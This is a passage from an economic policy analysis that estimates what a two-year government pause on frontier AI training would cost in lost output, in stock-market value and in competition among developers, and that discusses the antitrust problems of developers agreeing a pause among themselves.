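The share dependent on frontier research has by far the widest effect, and its high value is the hardest to check. Logs of how companies use their chips would show how much compute goes to research today, but not whether a bank will want three times as much of an unchanged model in 2028. Companies that sell inference might have useful evidence, such as how fast customers' use of a model grows in the months after its release, but they have no experience of a two-year gap between frontier models.

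### Would a halt cause a recession?

Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment company BlackRock, thinks the danger is much greater. In a television interview in October 2026, he said "we will be in a recession" if the country has some sort of moratorium, because so much of the economy depends on the buildout (Compute Forecast's *BlackRock's Larry Fink Warns AI Data Center Halt Risks Recession* (2026)). BlackRock invests in AI infrastructure and would lose from a moratorium, which is a reason to check the claim.

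Fink was talking about a halt to data-centre construction, which would cut investment more than the reference pause. In the extreme case, all US investment in data centres and their equipment, 2.5% of GDP, stops. Output then falls by about 0.6% at the middle import share and multiplier, and by about 1.1% at the high values. The economy grew at an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter and faster in the third, so the lost spending would slow growth a lot without making the economy shrink.

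That calculation may even be too pessimistic, since other industries could use some of the resources that data centres gave up. Furman finds that construction outside data centres and power, adjusted for costs, fell by 13% over the past year, and factory construction by 22%. Baker (2026) argues in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that AI is directly taking resources from other investment, citing widespread reports that businesses cannot find construction workers. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, also thinks technology spending has displaced other business investment, which fell year on year for six consecutive quarters.

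Equipment is also scarce. Bernstein and Bloom report waits of up to four years for large transformers and switchgear. If a data-centre developer gave up its place in the queue, a factory or utility could get a transformer sooner.

This reply is strongest for resources that other builders already want, and weaker where a factory was unprofitable anyway. Some of the decline in other construction probably has causes besides AI, and those projects would not come back just because electricians became available. Even viable projects need permits and designs before construction can start.

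Lower interest rates would help in a similar way, because a halt would relieve some of the pressure that keeps rates high. Furman, in *What If?*, estimates that the boom and the accompanying share gains have raised the Federal Reserve's main interest rate by about 0.35 percentage points. Many people also blame AI for most of the roughly one-percentage-point rise in the ten-year government bond rate over the past year, though Baker has doubts. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that AI has pushed up prices, especially for memory chips, enough to raise headline inflation.

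In 2025 Furman's very rough guess was that lower interest rates and electricity prices might replace about half of AI's contribution, according to Fortune. Halving the estimates above would count much of this relief twice, though, because the multiplier comes from a simulation in which the Federal Reserve already adjusts rates.

The other common reply to Fink is that demand for inference would continue. Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, expects a retreat in AI investment to slow US growth but not to cause a recession, provided that demand for AI services stays firm (EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026)). That demand keeps revenue coming in for chip owners, which helps them pay their debts and avoid the kind of forced selling that spreads trouble to other companies. If customers lost interest in models that had stopped improving,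 the firm's forecast would no longer apply.

Fink's best remaining argument is about financial markets. When Furman runs his simulation in reverse, ending the data-centre boom and erasing the gains in AI shares, he gets "nothing resembling a recession". But he also warns in *What If?* that FRB/US tends to show small responses and has important limitations in dealing with the financial system. A recession caused by a pause would probably start in financial markets, with frightened lenders and falling share prices, so the model is least reliable on the risk Fink raises.

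### The first year and the adjustment after it

In Furman's reversal, growth is about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. These losses add up, so the gap in output can keep widening even as growth recovers. An economy that would have grown by 2% in both years grows by 1.5% and then 1.75%, and ends the second year about 0.75% smaller than it would have been.

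Investment would probably not collapse as soon as a pause began. Capital Economics points to long project timelines, and a builder halfway through a data centre will usually finish it. Companies can cancel or postpone chip orders more easily than half-built structures. Spending cuts would therefore fall more on chips, which come from abroad, and this would limit the domestic loss in 2027.

Share prices, by contrast, react at once. Chinn's *An AI Boom Reversal* (Econbrowser, 2026) uses an estimate that Americans spend about 2.7 cents less per year for each dollar of share wealth they lose. A fall of $3 trillion, about the size he considered after the market's drop in the autumn, would therefore cut consumption by about $81 billion a year, twice the middle estimate of the loss from lower investment. Chinn concludes that such an effect would not by itself push growth below zero, but adds that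 a disorderly fall would increase uncertainty, which also discourages spending.

A $10 trillion fall in stock market value would cut consumption by about $270 billion a year. Even a fall of that size would be smaller than the mildest crash that Mitra and Rapach (2026) study in *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, a 25% drop in the S&P 500 index of large American companies. They project that such crashes would cut consumption substantially, with serious consequences for the business cycle.

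The year-by-year estimate combines the two effects. In the low case, share prices soon recover because investors know when the halt will end. In the middle case, shares lose $3 trillion in value, but by 2028 lower interest rates and work in other industries have offset the drop in shareholders' spending. In the high case, shares lose $10 trillion in value and nothing offsets the drop in spending.

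| Lost US output | 2027 | 2028 | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $3 billion | $3 billion | $6 billion |
| Middle | $120 billion | $40 billion | $160 billion |
| High | $600 billion | $600 billion | $1.2 trillion |

The middle case takes about a third of a percentage point off growth in 2027, which most people would not notice. The high case takes off nearly two points. If the economy would otherwise have grown at 2.2%, its rate in the second quarter of 2026, it would barely grow at all, and a credit crisis as well could cause the recession that Fink predicts. That outcome requires both that most of the industry's investment depends on new models and that the market falls a lot.

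Over its two years, the reference pause cuts US investment by about $300 billion in the middle case (range $60 billion to $1.4 trillion) and US output by about $160 billion (range $6 billion to $1.2 trillion). Some of the investment would return after 2028, because companies that had postponed buying chips would need them to resume research.

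## Estimating losses and gains for companies and investors

Nobody has yet seen how share prices react to an actual pause. Analysts can look at how prices moved when a slowdown suddenly seemed more likely, as in September 2026, or model the profits that companies would lose. Share prices give a fair idea of which companies investors expect to suffer, but not of how much. Models produce exact figures, but these depend heavily on assumptions about what happens after the pause ends.

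### How an event study works

An event study estimates what a piece of news cost a company by comparing its share price with what the price would probably have been without the news. Economists choose a period short enough that little else happened. They work out how the shares would normally have moved, given what the rest of the market did, and subtract that from the actual change:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

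Suppose a chipmaker worth $1 trillion falls 6% on a day when the market falls 0.5%, and its shares usually move twice as much as the market. The expected return is −1% and the abnormal return is −5%, so the news cost the owners about $50 billion.

News about a possible pause needs one more step, because it only changes the chance that a pause will happen:

cost of a certain pause ≈ abnormal loss ÷ change in probability

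If the news raised the chance of a pause from 5% to 15%, the $50 billion loss implies that a pause would cost the company about $500 billion. If the chance rose by only five points, the implied cost doubles to $1 trillion, the company's entire value. Nobody can observe the change in probability directly, so that change is usually the weakest part of the estimate.

### The first trading day after Amodei's essay

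Amodei published his essay on a Saturday, so investors in New York could not trade on it until Monday 14 September. The table shows closing prices. The figures for chip shares, Nvidia and CrowdStrike come from 金融界's *AI“降速”呼声引爆芯片股抛售潮，美债破5%叠加银行利空，美股遭遇三重利空围剿* (2026), and those for the other four companies come from Yicai's *美股收跌* (2026). The last column subtracts the 0.48% fall in the S&P 500.

| | Change on the day | Change relative to the S&P 500 |
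|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (30 chip companies) | −5.9% | −5.4% |
| Nvidia | −3.4% | −2.9% |
| Amazon | −1.3% | −0.8% |
| Microsoft | +2.0% | +2.5% |
| Meta | +2.7% | +3.2% |
| Alphabet | +3.1% | +3.6% |
| CrowdStrike (security software) | +13.9% | +14.3% |

Chip shares usually move more than the market, so their abnormal fall was probably a little smaller than the table suggests. If they normally move twice as much as the market, the abnormal fall was about 4.9%. Media reports put the loss across the chip supply chain at more than $500 billion.

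Investors had other bad news that day. *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026) reports that oil rose to $105.68 a barrel, that the yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5% for the first time in nearly three years, and that much of Wall Street expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. Bank of America also forecast disappointing trading and investment-banking revenue.

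Those shocks do not easily explain why chip shares fell so much further than the rest. More companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell. The bank's forecast is also an unlikely cause of the losses in Asia, where markets close before New York opens. The Korean memory chip makers SK Hynix and Samsung Electronics lost more than 6% and 4% respectively, according to *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown* (Sunil, 2026).

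SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell 10.7% in Tokyo, but the drop is a poor guide to the cost of a slowdown. Altman had endorsed Amodei's proposal that weekend and had also said that OpenAI would probably wait until 2027 to go public. That delay postpones a large payout for SoftBank even if no one slows AI development, and one day's price change is not enough to tell how much of the drop came from each piece of news.

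Chip shares also fall this far without any news of a slowdown. The same index lost 12% in two days in early July, when investors were moving money from chips into software (Constantin, 2026, *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days*). It fell 6.7% on 22 October and 7.9% on 24 November, when investors worried about the returns on AI spending. A fall of 5.9% is therefore large but not rare for these shares. The gap between software and chips was more unusual. A leading software fund beat a leading chip fund by 10.7 percentage points, the widest one-day gap on record (정, 2026, *AI 속도조절론에 뉴욕증시 희비 갈려⋯반도체 ↓ 보안주 ↑*).

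Investors also disagreed about what a slowdown would mean. Morgan Stanley thought it would lower forecast demand for training compute, while the research firm Bernstein replied that slower development need not reduce spending on compute. Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at UBS, called the prospect a considerable new risk for chip shares but doubted that a large slowdown would follow, according to APA's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026). Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson said the laboratories were not slowing down until they announced a halt to training, which they had not done.

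These doubts make it hard to estimate the cost of a pause from the fall. If the essay raised the chance of a pause by ten percentage points, the 5.4% relative fall implies that a pause that was certain to happen would cut the value of chip companies by about 54%. A rise of five points would imply a loss of 108%, which is impossible. But even a rise of ten points seems too large, because Amodei had rejected a full halt, and Trump, whose administration would have had to impose one, rejected even a slowdown. At least part of the fall must therefore have come from something else, perhaps nervousness or an expectation of slower spending without any pause.

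The fall did not last either. The chip index closed at 13,217.82 on 6 October, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026). That was about 12% above its level before the essay. The recovery means that the $500 billion is a bad estimate of a lasting loss. It does not prove that a slowdown would cost chipmakers nothing, because other news also moved the index in those three weeks.

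### McCluskey's model of a two-year pause

The most detailed attempt to calculate the loss directly comes from the investor Peter McCluskey, who published it in May 2026 on the blog Bayesian Investor. He wanted to protect his own investments and to predict how much political opposition a pause would face. In his scenario, an international agency restricts AI development for two years from the start of 2028. The restrictions cut training spending by 90% at first and slow progress in AI capabilities to a fifth of its normal speed. Cheaper compute encourages more inference, which makes up for some of the loss.

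In McCluskey's scenario without a pause, AI revenue grows from $570 billion in 2026 to about $200 trillion in 2040, more than the world economy produces today, and economic growth rises gradually to 30% a year. He describes this growth path as mostly a guess at what markets will expect in 2028, after AI has surprised them in 2027. He also assumes that share prices before the pause are not a bubble. In the scenario with a pause, training later resumes under regulation, and AI progresses at half its unregulated speed.

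His median result is an immediate fall of 27.8% in the S&P 500, which shrinks to 17.6% after a year.

| Sector | Value before the pause | Immediate fall | Fall after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | $8 trillion | 56% | 50% |
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | 34% | 24% |
| Frontier laboratories | $3 trillion | 69% | 64% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | 44% | 34% |
| Other companies in the S&P 500 | $35 trillion | 12% | 0.6% |
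| Total | $72 trillion | $20.0 trillion (28%) | $12.7 trillion (18%) |

The immediate fall is larger because McCluskey expects frightened investors to overreact and some who bought with borrowed money to sell. He expects companies outside AI to recover almost completely, helped by lower interest rates. He predicts rates of about 7% in 2029 with the pause and 11% without any AI regulation.

He tests the result by changing his assumptions. The S&P 500 falls by 18.9% if AI matters less to economic growth and little of its value depends on new training runs, and by 35.9% if AI matters a great deal to growth and much of its value depends on new runs. These tests keep the same basic structure, including the explosive growth before the pause and the slow progress after it, so the true uncertainty is wider than that range.

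### Why the length of the pause hardly matters in the model

A one-year pause cuts the S&P 500 by 27.5% in the model, and a four-year pause cuts it by 29.6%. The three extra years without normal AI research add only about two percentage points to investors' losses because AI progress is slow after either pause.

During the two-year pause, AI advances at a fifth of its usual speed, which loses 1.6 years of progress. For the eleven years from 2030 through 2040, it advances at half speed and loses another 5.5 years. This later slowdown accounts for more than three quarters of the total delay of 7.1 years. A four-year pause raises the total only to 7.7 years, because AI would have advanced at half speed during the extra two years anyway.

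The estimate changes greatly under a different assumption about what happens after the pause. The right-hand column below shows the total undiscounted revenue lost to 2040 if revenue stays at its 2027 level during the pause and then follows McCluskey's original path one, two or four years late.

| Length of pause | Fall in the S&P 500 in McCluskey's model | Revenue lost by 2040 if full speed resumes |
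|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 27.5% | $200 trillion |
| 2 years | 27.8% | $342 trillion |
| 4 years | 29.6% | $511 trillion |

With a full resumption, losses depend heavily on how long the pause lasts. On McCluskey's own revenue path, a two-year pause loses $543 trillion by 2040, about 59% more than the $342 trillion here. Even the lower figure overstates the cost of a delay, because it includes revenue that is only postponed to 2041 or 2042.

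The reference pause ends on a fixed date and lets companies use all their compute for research afterwards. If investors believed that promise, they would lose much less than in McCluskey's scenario. But they might reasonably doubt it, because a government that had stopped AI research once could do so again. If they did, some of the loss in his model would appear on the first day, even if research eventually resumed at full speed.

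### The $839 trillion figure

The model's summary also includes an "implied AI sector market cap loss" of $839.51 trillion, which cannot be right if the whole market loses $20 trillion, less than a fortieth as much. Shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, and the AI companies in the table are worth $37 trillion before the pause.

The $839.51 trillion figure seems to count future revenue twice. It is 7.5 times $111.93 trillion, the model's present value of the lost AI revenue. When investors value a company at 7.5 times its sales, they apply the multiple to a single year's sales to account for all the years that follow. The $111.93 trillion already includes the years to 2040, so there is no reason to multiply it.

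Companies also keep only part of their revenue as profit. If AI companies kept 20%, the lost revenue would mean about $22 trillion of lost profit in present value, not far from the $15.8 trillion loss in the model's four AI sectors. The headline total of $20 trillion is calculated from the percentage falls by sector and does not appear to use the $839 trillion figure, so the mistake alone does not discredit it.

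### Why hyperscalers fall in the model but rose in September

In McCluskey's model, the hyperscalers (Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) lose 34%, but three of them rose on 14 September. In Roytburg (2026), *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, Luria explains the rise by arguing that if AI stops improving quickly, these companies can stop building data centres and "digest what they have", so revenue keeps coming in while spending falls. He compares this to Amazon's cutback in warehouse building after the pandemic, when it kept using its existing capacity and its cash flow surged.

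Both results could be right under different conditions. Suppose a company is about to spend $100 billion on data centres whose future profits are worth $90 billion today. Its owners gain $10 billion if a pause stops the project. If the profits are worth $130 billion, they lose $30 billion. McCluskey assumes that investors before the pause are right to expect enormous profits from AI, so his hyperscalers lose from a pause. In the autumn of 2026, many investors seemed to fear that the data centres would be worth less than they cost. On 22 October, Meta reported better revenue than expected and raised the lower end of its spending forecast, and its shares fell about 7%, according to 박 (2026), in *뉴욕증시, AI 수익성 우려에 기술주 급락…반도체지수 6.7% ↓*.

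September is only weak evidence for Luria's view, though. Amazon fell that day, and Oracle was down about 4% in early trading amid reports of layoffs, according to 21世纪经济报道's *美股半导体、存储芯片、光通信重挫，美光跌超7%，英伟达跌超3%* (2026). A hyperscaler that has already committed to buying chips or leasing buildings also cannot save all the money it planned to spend. Companies whose plans are still easy to cancel gain the most, and they are probably not the ones that have borrowed the most to expand.

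### What caused the November fall

US share prices fell by about $3 trillion in early November 2026, just after Democrats won both houses of Congress. If fear of regulation caused the fall, it would help show what investors expect a pause to cost. Trump blamed the election, writing on 5 November that "The Stock Market crashed today because the Dumocrats had a big Tuesday." MacCarthy and Klaus call this a rewriting of history and blame overinvestment and doubtful revenue instead.

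The timing partly supports them. Chip shares fell on eight consecutive trading days to 16 October, losing 15.7% altogether, and Gartner published its warning about AI revenue in the middle of that slide. Shares in CoreWeave, a neocloud that rents out AI chips, fell 17% in mid-October, and other neoclouds fell too. The chip index dropped again on 22 October. A market strategist quoted by 박 said the worry had shifted from the technology to how everyone could raise money at the same time.

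Doubts about revenue had clearly hurt AI shares before the election, but that does not establish what caused the fall in November. Investors may have expected a Democratic victory and sold early, and the size of the victory could still have surprised them. However, they knew much of the result by Wednesday morning, and Trump's post came on Thursday, two days after the vote. If most of the fall came on Thursday, the election is a less convincing explanation.

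The two explanations also overlap. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and by one estimate half of the planned US capacity could face stricter local scrutiny. Limits on construction would reduce chip orders, hurting Nvidia, but they might also prevent the oversupply that worries lenders. Such limits would not amount to a halt in frontier training, so an investor could have sold chip shares because of the election and still thought a pause very unlikely.

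A better test would compare companies, as the September table does. If investors mainly feared regulation, American AI laboratories and chipmakers should have fallen further than foreign competitors beyond the reach of Congress, whereas if they were mainly worried about revenue, the most indebted companies should have fallen most. The October losses at neoclouds fit the second pattern, but they came before the fall in dispute. Later prices are even harder to interpret. Nvidia jumped 31.5% on 23 November, when Huang returned as chief executive, and fell 5.9% the next day, moves that had little to do with regulation or revenue.

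Most likely, weak revenue expectations made AI shares fragile and the election added to the selling. There is no good way to divide the $3 trillion between these two causes, so none of it can be used as a measured cost of a pause.

### How losses reach lenders

A shareholder can lose money without owing anyone anything, but a borrower who loses money may be unable to pay. Neoclouds are the obvious weak point, because many bought their chips with debt. Suppose one has borrowed $8 billion to buy chips that it rents out for $3.5 billion a year. It pays $0.7 billion in running costs, $0.8 billion in interest and $1.6 billion a year towards repaying the loan, and has $0.4 billion left. If rents fall by a third, it is short by nearly $0.8 billion a year. Even a fall of 12% is enough to stop it paying in full. (All these figures are invented.)

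Long contracts protect a neocloud only if its customers can pay. Some of the biggest customers are frontier laboratories, which would be renting chips for research that the pause forbids. A laboratory might resell the computing time, use it for inference, or ask for easier terms. If the laboratories' own customers lose interest in ageing models, both the laboratories and the neoclouds that rent to them would get into financial trouble.

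Lenders with AI chips as collateral would gain little by waiting for a pause to end. If a chip earns well for only four or five years, a two-year pause could use up close to half of its useful life. A lender that seizes the chips would have to sell or rent them in a market already weakened by the pause, which would lower the value of other lenders' collateral too.

Bond investors were already worried before any pause. CoreWeave's bond yields and the cost of insuring its debt against default were still high on 22 October, when its shares fell another 10%. The shares partly recovered in November after the company reported its results. A pause would therefore hit some borrowers when new loans were already expensive, though lower interest rates across the economy would help those that could still borrow.

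Losses may be slower to appear at private lenders, such as credit funds that lend money from insurers and pension funds. Their loans rarely trade, so nobody has to reprice them daily. A fund can give a struggling neocloud more time to repay, which is sensible if the halt ends on schedule and chip rents recover, but the extension can also hide a bad loan until several other borrowers fail. To estimate the potential losses, regulators would need to know who lent to whom and how many loans depend on the same few laboratories paying their bills.

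Investors who borrow to buy shares can spread the losses further. This margin debt reached a record $1.502 trillion in the United States in June 2026, 77% more than fourteen months earlier, according to 金融界's *三家AI实验室呼吁放缓模型迭代，费城半导体指数跌幅扩大至6%，美股保证金债务遭三重利空围攻* (2026). Suppose an investor owns $100 of shares, half of them bought with a loan, and the broker requires the investor's own stake to be at least 25% of the total. If the shares fall to $60, the stake is $10, or 17%. Unless the investor adds cash, they have to sell $20 of shares, a third of what is left, and the sale pushes prices down for everyone else.

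Margin debt grew by 80% in the year before the dot-com crash of 2000 and by 66% in the year to July 2007, just before the financial crisis. But there are only a few such cases, and margin debt naturally grows when share prices do, so it is better evidence about how fast a fall could spread than about whether one will happen.

### Share offerings by AI companies

AI laboratories spend heavily before they earn, so they depend on continued investment. Anthropic went public in November, in the largest share offering ever. MacCarthy and Klaus recount that it had lowered its target valuation from $2 trillion to between $1.3 trillion and $1.5 trillion. On the fourth day of trading, the shares fell 6.5% to $81.91, below the $83 offering price for the first time (정, 2026, *젠슨 황 효과 하루만에 꺾여...나스닥 1.5% ↓ 필반 7.88% ↓*). Anthropic keeps the money from that sale whatever happens in 2027, and the people who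 bought the shares would bear much of the loss from a pause.

OpenAI is in a more awkward position because its planned offering in 2027 would fall inside the reference pause. It would have to ask investors to pay for growth while the law forbade it to build better models. But it might also need less from them, since it would spend less on research and its existing models would still earn money. A company that could renegotiate its compute contracts might get through the pause comfortably, but one that had committed to years of payments for research compute might have to sell shares at a low price, giving new investors a larger part of the company at the existing owners' expense.

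### Pensions and household spending

Many people who have never chosen to buy AI shares own some through a pension or an index fund. If a pension fund had half its money in a fund that tracks the S&P 500, McCluskey's figure of an immediate 27.8% fall would cost it about 14% of its assets. A $3 trillion loss on his $72 trillion total, or about 4%, would cost it roughly 2%.

Who bears that loss depends on the type of pension. If the pension is whatever is in the worker's account, the worker bears it, and someone about to retire has little time to recover. If the employer or government has promised a fixed pension, it has to make up the shortfall. Lower interest rates would raise the value of such a fund's bonds, but they would also raise the present value of the pensions it has promised, which can leave the fund worse off overall.

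Households that lose wealth also spend less. At the rate used above, 2.7 cents a year for each dollar lost, McCluskey's figure of a $20 trillion fall implies that spending would drop by about $540 billion a year. His figure for the fall after one year, $12.7 trillion, implies a drop of about $340 billion, which would still be a serious shock.

The rate is an average, and the response to a pause could differ. People tend to adjust their spending gradually, so a fall in share prices that reverses within months should matter less than one that lasts. Rich households own most shares and can usually keep spending through a bad year. Foreigners own some American shares, and their losses have little effect on US spending. Applying 2.7 cents to the whole fall therefore probably overstates the loss of US spending, unless a credit crisis frightens people who own no shares into spending less. The estimates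 of lost output already include this spending, so adding it again would count it twice.

### Who gains

Security companies did best on 14 September. CrowdStrike reached a record high, Palo Alto Networks rose 13%, and Okta rose 12%. The investment bank Evercore ISI expected demand for security and monitoring to continue even if AI development slowed. But these companies' gains probably reflect Amodei's warning about swarms of AI agents at least as much as the prospect of a slowdown, because the warning is a reason to buy security software whatever happens to AI research.

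Shares in other software companies had fallen earlier because investors feared that AI would undercut their products. Intuit, which sells tax and accounting software, rose 5.5% that day, and the design-software company Autodesk rose 7.8%. A pause would give such companies two more years before they faced better AI competitors. The benefit looks real but uncertain, since existing models can already write software and customers could keep learning to use them. Holloway (2026), in *The Weekly Close*, reports that the pattern had reversed by 26 September, with chip shares up and software shares down.

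Companies that rent compute would also gain from lower prices, as would businesses that compete with data centres for loans, electricians or memory chips. These gains would be spread over many companies and would not show up clearly in any one share price, while a chipmaker's loss would be easy to see. A list of the largest share price changes would therefore overstate the cost of a pause to investors as a group.

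### The range for the reference pause

A rough estimate can use McCluskey's values for AI companies without his assumption of slow progress afterwards:

lost value = value of AI companies × share that depends on new frontier models × fall in that share

He values the four AI sectors in his table at $37 trillion in 2028, and a lower starting value would reduce every result in proportion. His low, medium and high settings for the share that depends on training new models are 25%, 50% and 80%. Some evidence supports the lower end. According to MacCarthy and Klaus, spending on Fable 5, Anthropic's largest and most expensive model when it came out, levelled off at about 11% of the revenue from the company's tools. But cheaper models also improve because of frontier research, so the 11% figure understates the dependence.

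If the pause only delays profits by two years, their value falls by 9% at a discount rate of 5% a year, or by 17% at 10%. The high case assumes a fall of 34%, the same as for McCluskey's hyperscalers, because some customers never return and investors doubt that research will resume freely.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of AI companies | $37 trillion | $37 trillion | $37 trillion |
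| Share that depends on new frontier models | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Fall in that share | 9% | 17% | 34% |
| Lost value | $0.9 trillion | $3 trillion | $10 trillion |

In the low case, a rise of about 4% in the hyperscalers' shares would offset the whole loss. Three of the five rose by 2% to 3% in September on much vaguer news. The middle and high cases don't include any offsetting gains, which makes them somewhat pessimistic. McCluskey's $20 trillion figure is outside the range mainly because the pause he considers leads to a decade of slower progress, while the reference pause does not.

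The reference pause costs companies and investors about $3 trillion in market value in the middle case, with a range from close to zero to $10 trillion.

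## Judging the effect on competition between developers

A pause would cost some developers more than others. If everyone complies, frontier models stay about as good as they were when the pause began, and companies have to win customers in other ways. Some critics think a pause would protect the leading companies, while others expect it to help their rivals catch up. The outcome depends mainly on which developers the rule covers. Who makes the rule also matters, because competitors who agree among themselves to slow down may be breaking the law.

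### The market when everyone stops

A leading developer keeps its rank during the reference pause because no rival may overtake it with a larger model, but it loses the lead that its next model would have given it. A new model is most profitable in the months before competitors match it. A leader would normally release several new models over two years to stay ahead, but it can release none during the pause.

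For developers further back, a lot depends on the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Meta has trained models above it and has to stop along with the leaders. A developer that has never crossed the line may keep training up to it, and can close some of the gap because better methods get more out of the same compute. The time it needs is roughly:

years to catch up = ln(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ ln(yearly gain in efficiency)

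Suppose the best existing model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, 50 times the follower's limit. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the follower needs about 3.6 years to catch up, and the halt ends first. If they become ten times as efficient each year, it catches up in about 1.7 years. Lifland and his co-authors on SB 27 think methods are improving very fast, which makes the shorter time more likely, but a halt to the leaders' own research would slow that improvement. Followers can also train on answers bought from a leader's model (distillation). A leader can forbid this in its terms of service but cannot easily prevent it.

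Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would probably put the most downward pressure on prices. Any company with chips can sell access to one, so the price of access tends towards the cost of running the model. The closer these models get to the frontier, the smaller the premium a leading developer can charge for a better one.

Followers that catch up during a halt might later lose some of that gain, because the leaders have far more chips than most of them to put into research once the halt ends.

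During a pause, companies would compete on price, speed, reliability and the products they build around their models. They might not mind the change much. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race for the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch.

### What happens to prices and margins

A simple example shows why it matters so much whether followers catch up. Suppose a task costs $4 of computing on either of two models, and a customer values the leader's work at $12 and the follower's at $9. The follower can cut its price to $4, which would leave the customer $5 better off. The leader can therefore charge up to $7 before the customer switches. (All the figures are invented.)

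| | Value of leader's work | Value of follower's work | Leader's price | Leader's margin | Customer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause, leader releases its next model first | $15 | $9 | $10 | $6 | $5 |
| Pause, gap stays the same | $12 | $9 | $7 | $3 | $5 |
| Pause, follower catches up | $12 | $12 | $4 | $0 | $8 |
| Pause, follower leaves the market | $12 | none | up to $12 | up to $8 | as little as $0 |

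Real margins would not fall to zero, because customers have contracts and find it a nuisance to move their software to another model. Prices also stay above running costs while chips are scarce. The situation in the first row is also temporary. Once the follower has its own $12 model, the leader's price drops back to $7 and the customer gains $8, so even a pause that doesn't change margins can leave customers worse off.

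A long halt might also make it easier for companies to keep prices high without discussing them. A few sellers with unchanging products can watch each other's prices and learn that rivals will match any cut. A new model disrupts this pattern because it gives its developer a reason to go after rivals' customers.

### Does a pause protect the leaders or help the laggards?

Dave Karpf argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the leaders are serving themselves. He accepts that Amodei's worry about AI is genuine, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and would benefit from all of Amodei's proposals. One proposal would require every company to adopt the testing that Anthropic already does. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise the proposals if they ever hinder it.

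EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) adds that expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller and Chinese companies from catching up. A slowdown could also postpone stricter laws and give the laboratories a respectable excuse if their models stopped improving. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* objects particularly to restrictions on open-source models. It compares these restrictions to drug approval rules that brand-name manufacturers write and generic manufacturers can't afford to meet.

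Dan Ives, a technology analyst, expects nearly the opposite. He argues that if OpenAI and Anthropic slow down, Meta and other developers can use the time to catch up, and that China is not slowing down at all. Roytburg notes that the Chinese laboratory Z.AI raised another $5 billion on the weekend of Amodei's essay.

Ives and Karpf are mostly describing different policies. Ives describes a slowdown by the leaders alone, but in the reference pause Meta and the large Chinese developers stop too, so his argument applies only to developers below the threshold and to software companies that build on existing models. Karpf's argument depends on rules that burden rivals more than they burden Anthropic. The Trump administration has made both kinds of charge. Trump asked why company leaders would want regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", while Law360's *Trump Admin Calls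 AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the administration's view that they are trying to keep competitors out. It is hard to see how one policy could both bankrupt these companies and protect them from competition.

Amodei's writing partly supports the charge of self-interest. In September, he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is what one would expect if everyone keeps their rank. But he has also asked for policies that a company seeking only protection would avoid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him saying that compliance with a federal AI law should not shield companies from liability and that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws. His motives do not settle what a pause would do to the market, because a policy can be good, or can ruin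 competitors, whether the company supporting it is sincere or self-interested.

A pause's effect on competition depends heavily on the details of the rule. Compliance costs are the clearest example. If inspections and paperwork cost $50 million a year, a company with $10 billion of revenue loses 0.5% of it, and one with $100 million loses half. Exempting small developers removes that burden, but it also lets them keep training while the leaders are paused. A regulator therefore can't fully address both concerns by moving the exemption threshold, because a lower one protects the leaders and their margins, while a higher one helps followers and pushes prices down.

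A leader that keeps the chips freed by the halt can cut its prices below what a follower with few chips can afford, whereas a leader that rents them out helps its rivals compete. The rule should also specify whether a company may start selling a model that it had finished but not released when the halt began, since allowing this would favour whichever company had the best unreleased model.

The reference pause, as specified, probably helps small followers a little and narrows the leaders' margins compared with a boom. But it protects the leaders from one kind of rival, a rich newcomer that has never trained a large model and would have to wait until 2029 to do so.

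### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Governments impose the reference pause. Without a government rule, the companies would have to agree among themselves to pause, and antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing to supply less.

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that judges assess most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they condemn a few kinds without considering any justification, including agreements to limit output. A joint promise not to develop or release new models looks a lot like such an agreement.

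The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and others stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little risk. A formal contract between the companies carries the most risk. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. That is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. The commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating that make a pause work are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

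The obvious defence of a coordinated pause is safety, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. An association of engineers had argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. The Court held that Congress had already decided competition is good for the public, and judges could not decide otherwise. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause, since AI could do catastrophic harm to people who never bought anything from these companies. The Mercatus Center recommends a business-friendly test based on whether a collaboration is likely to hurt consumers. But even that test counts the suppression of innovation as a harm, and a pause restricts innovation on purpose.

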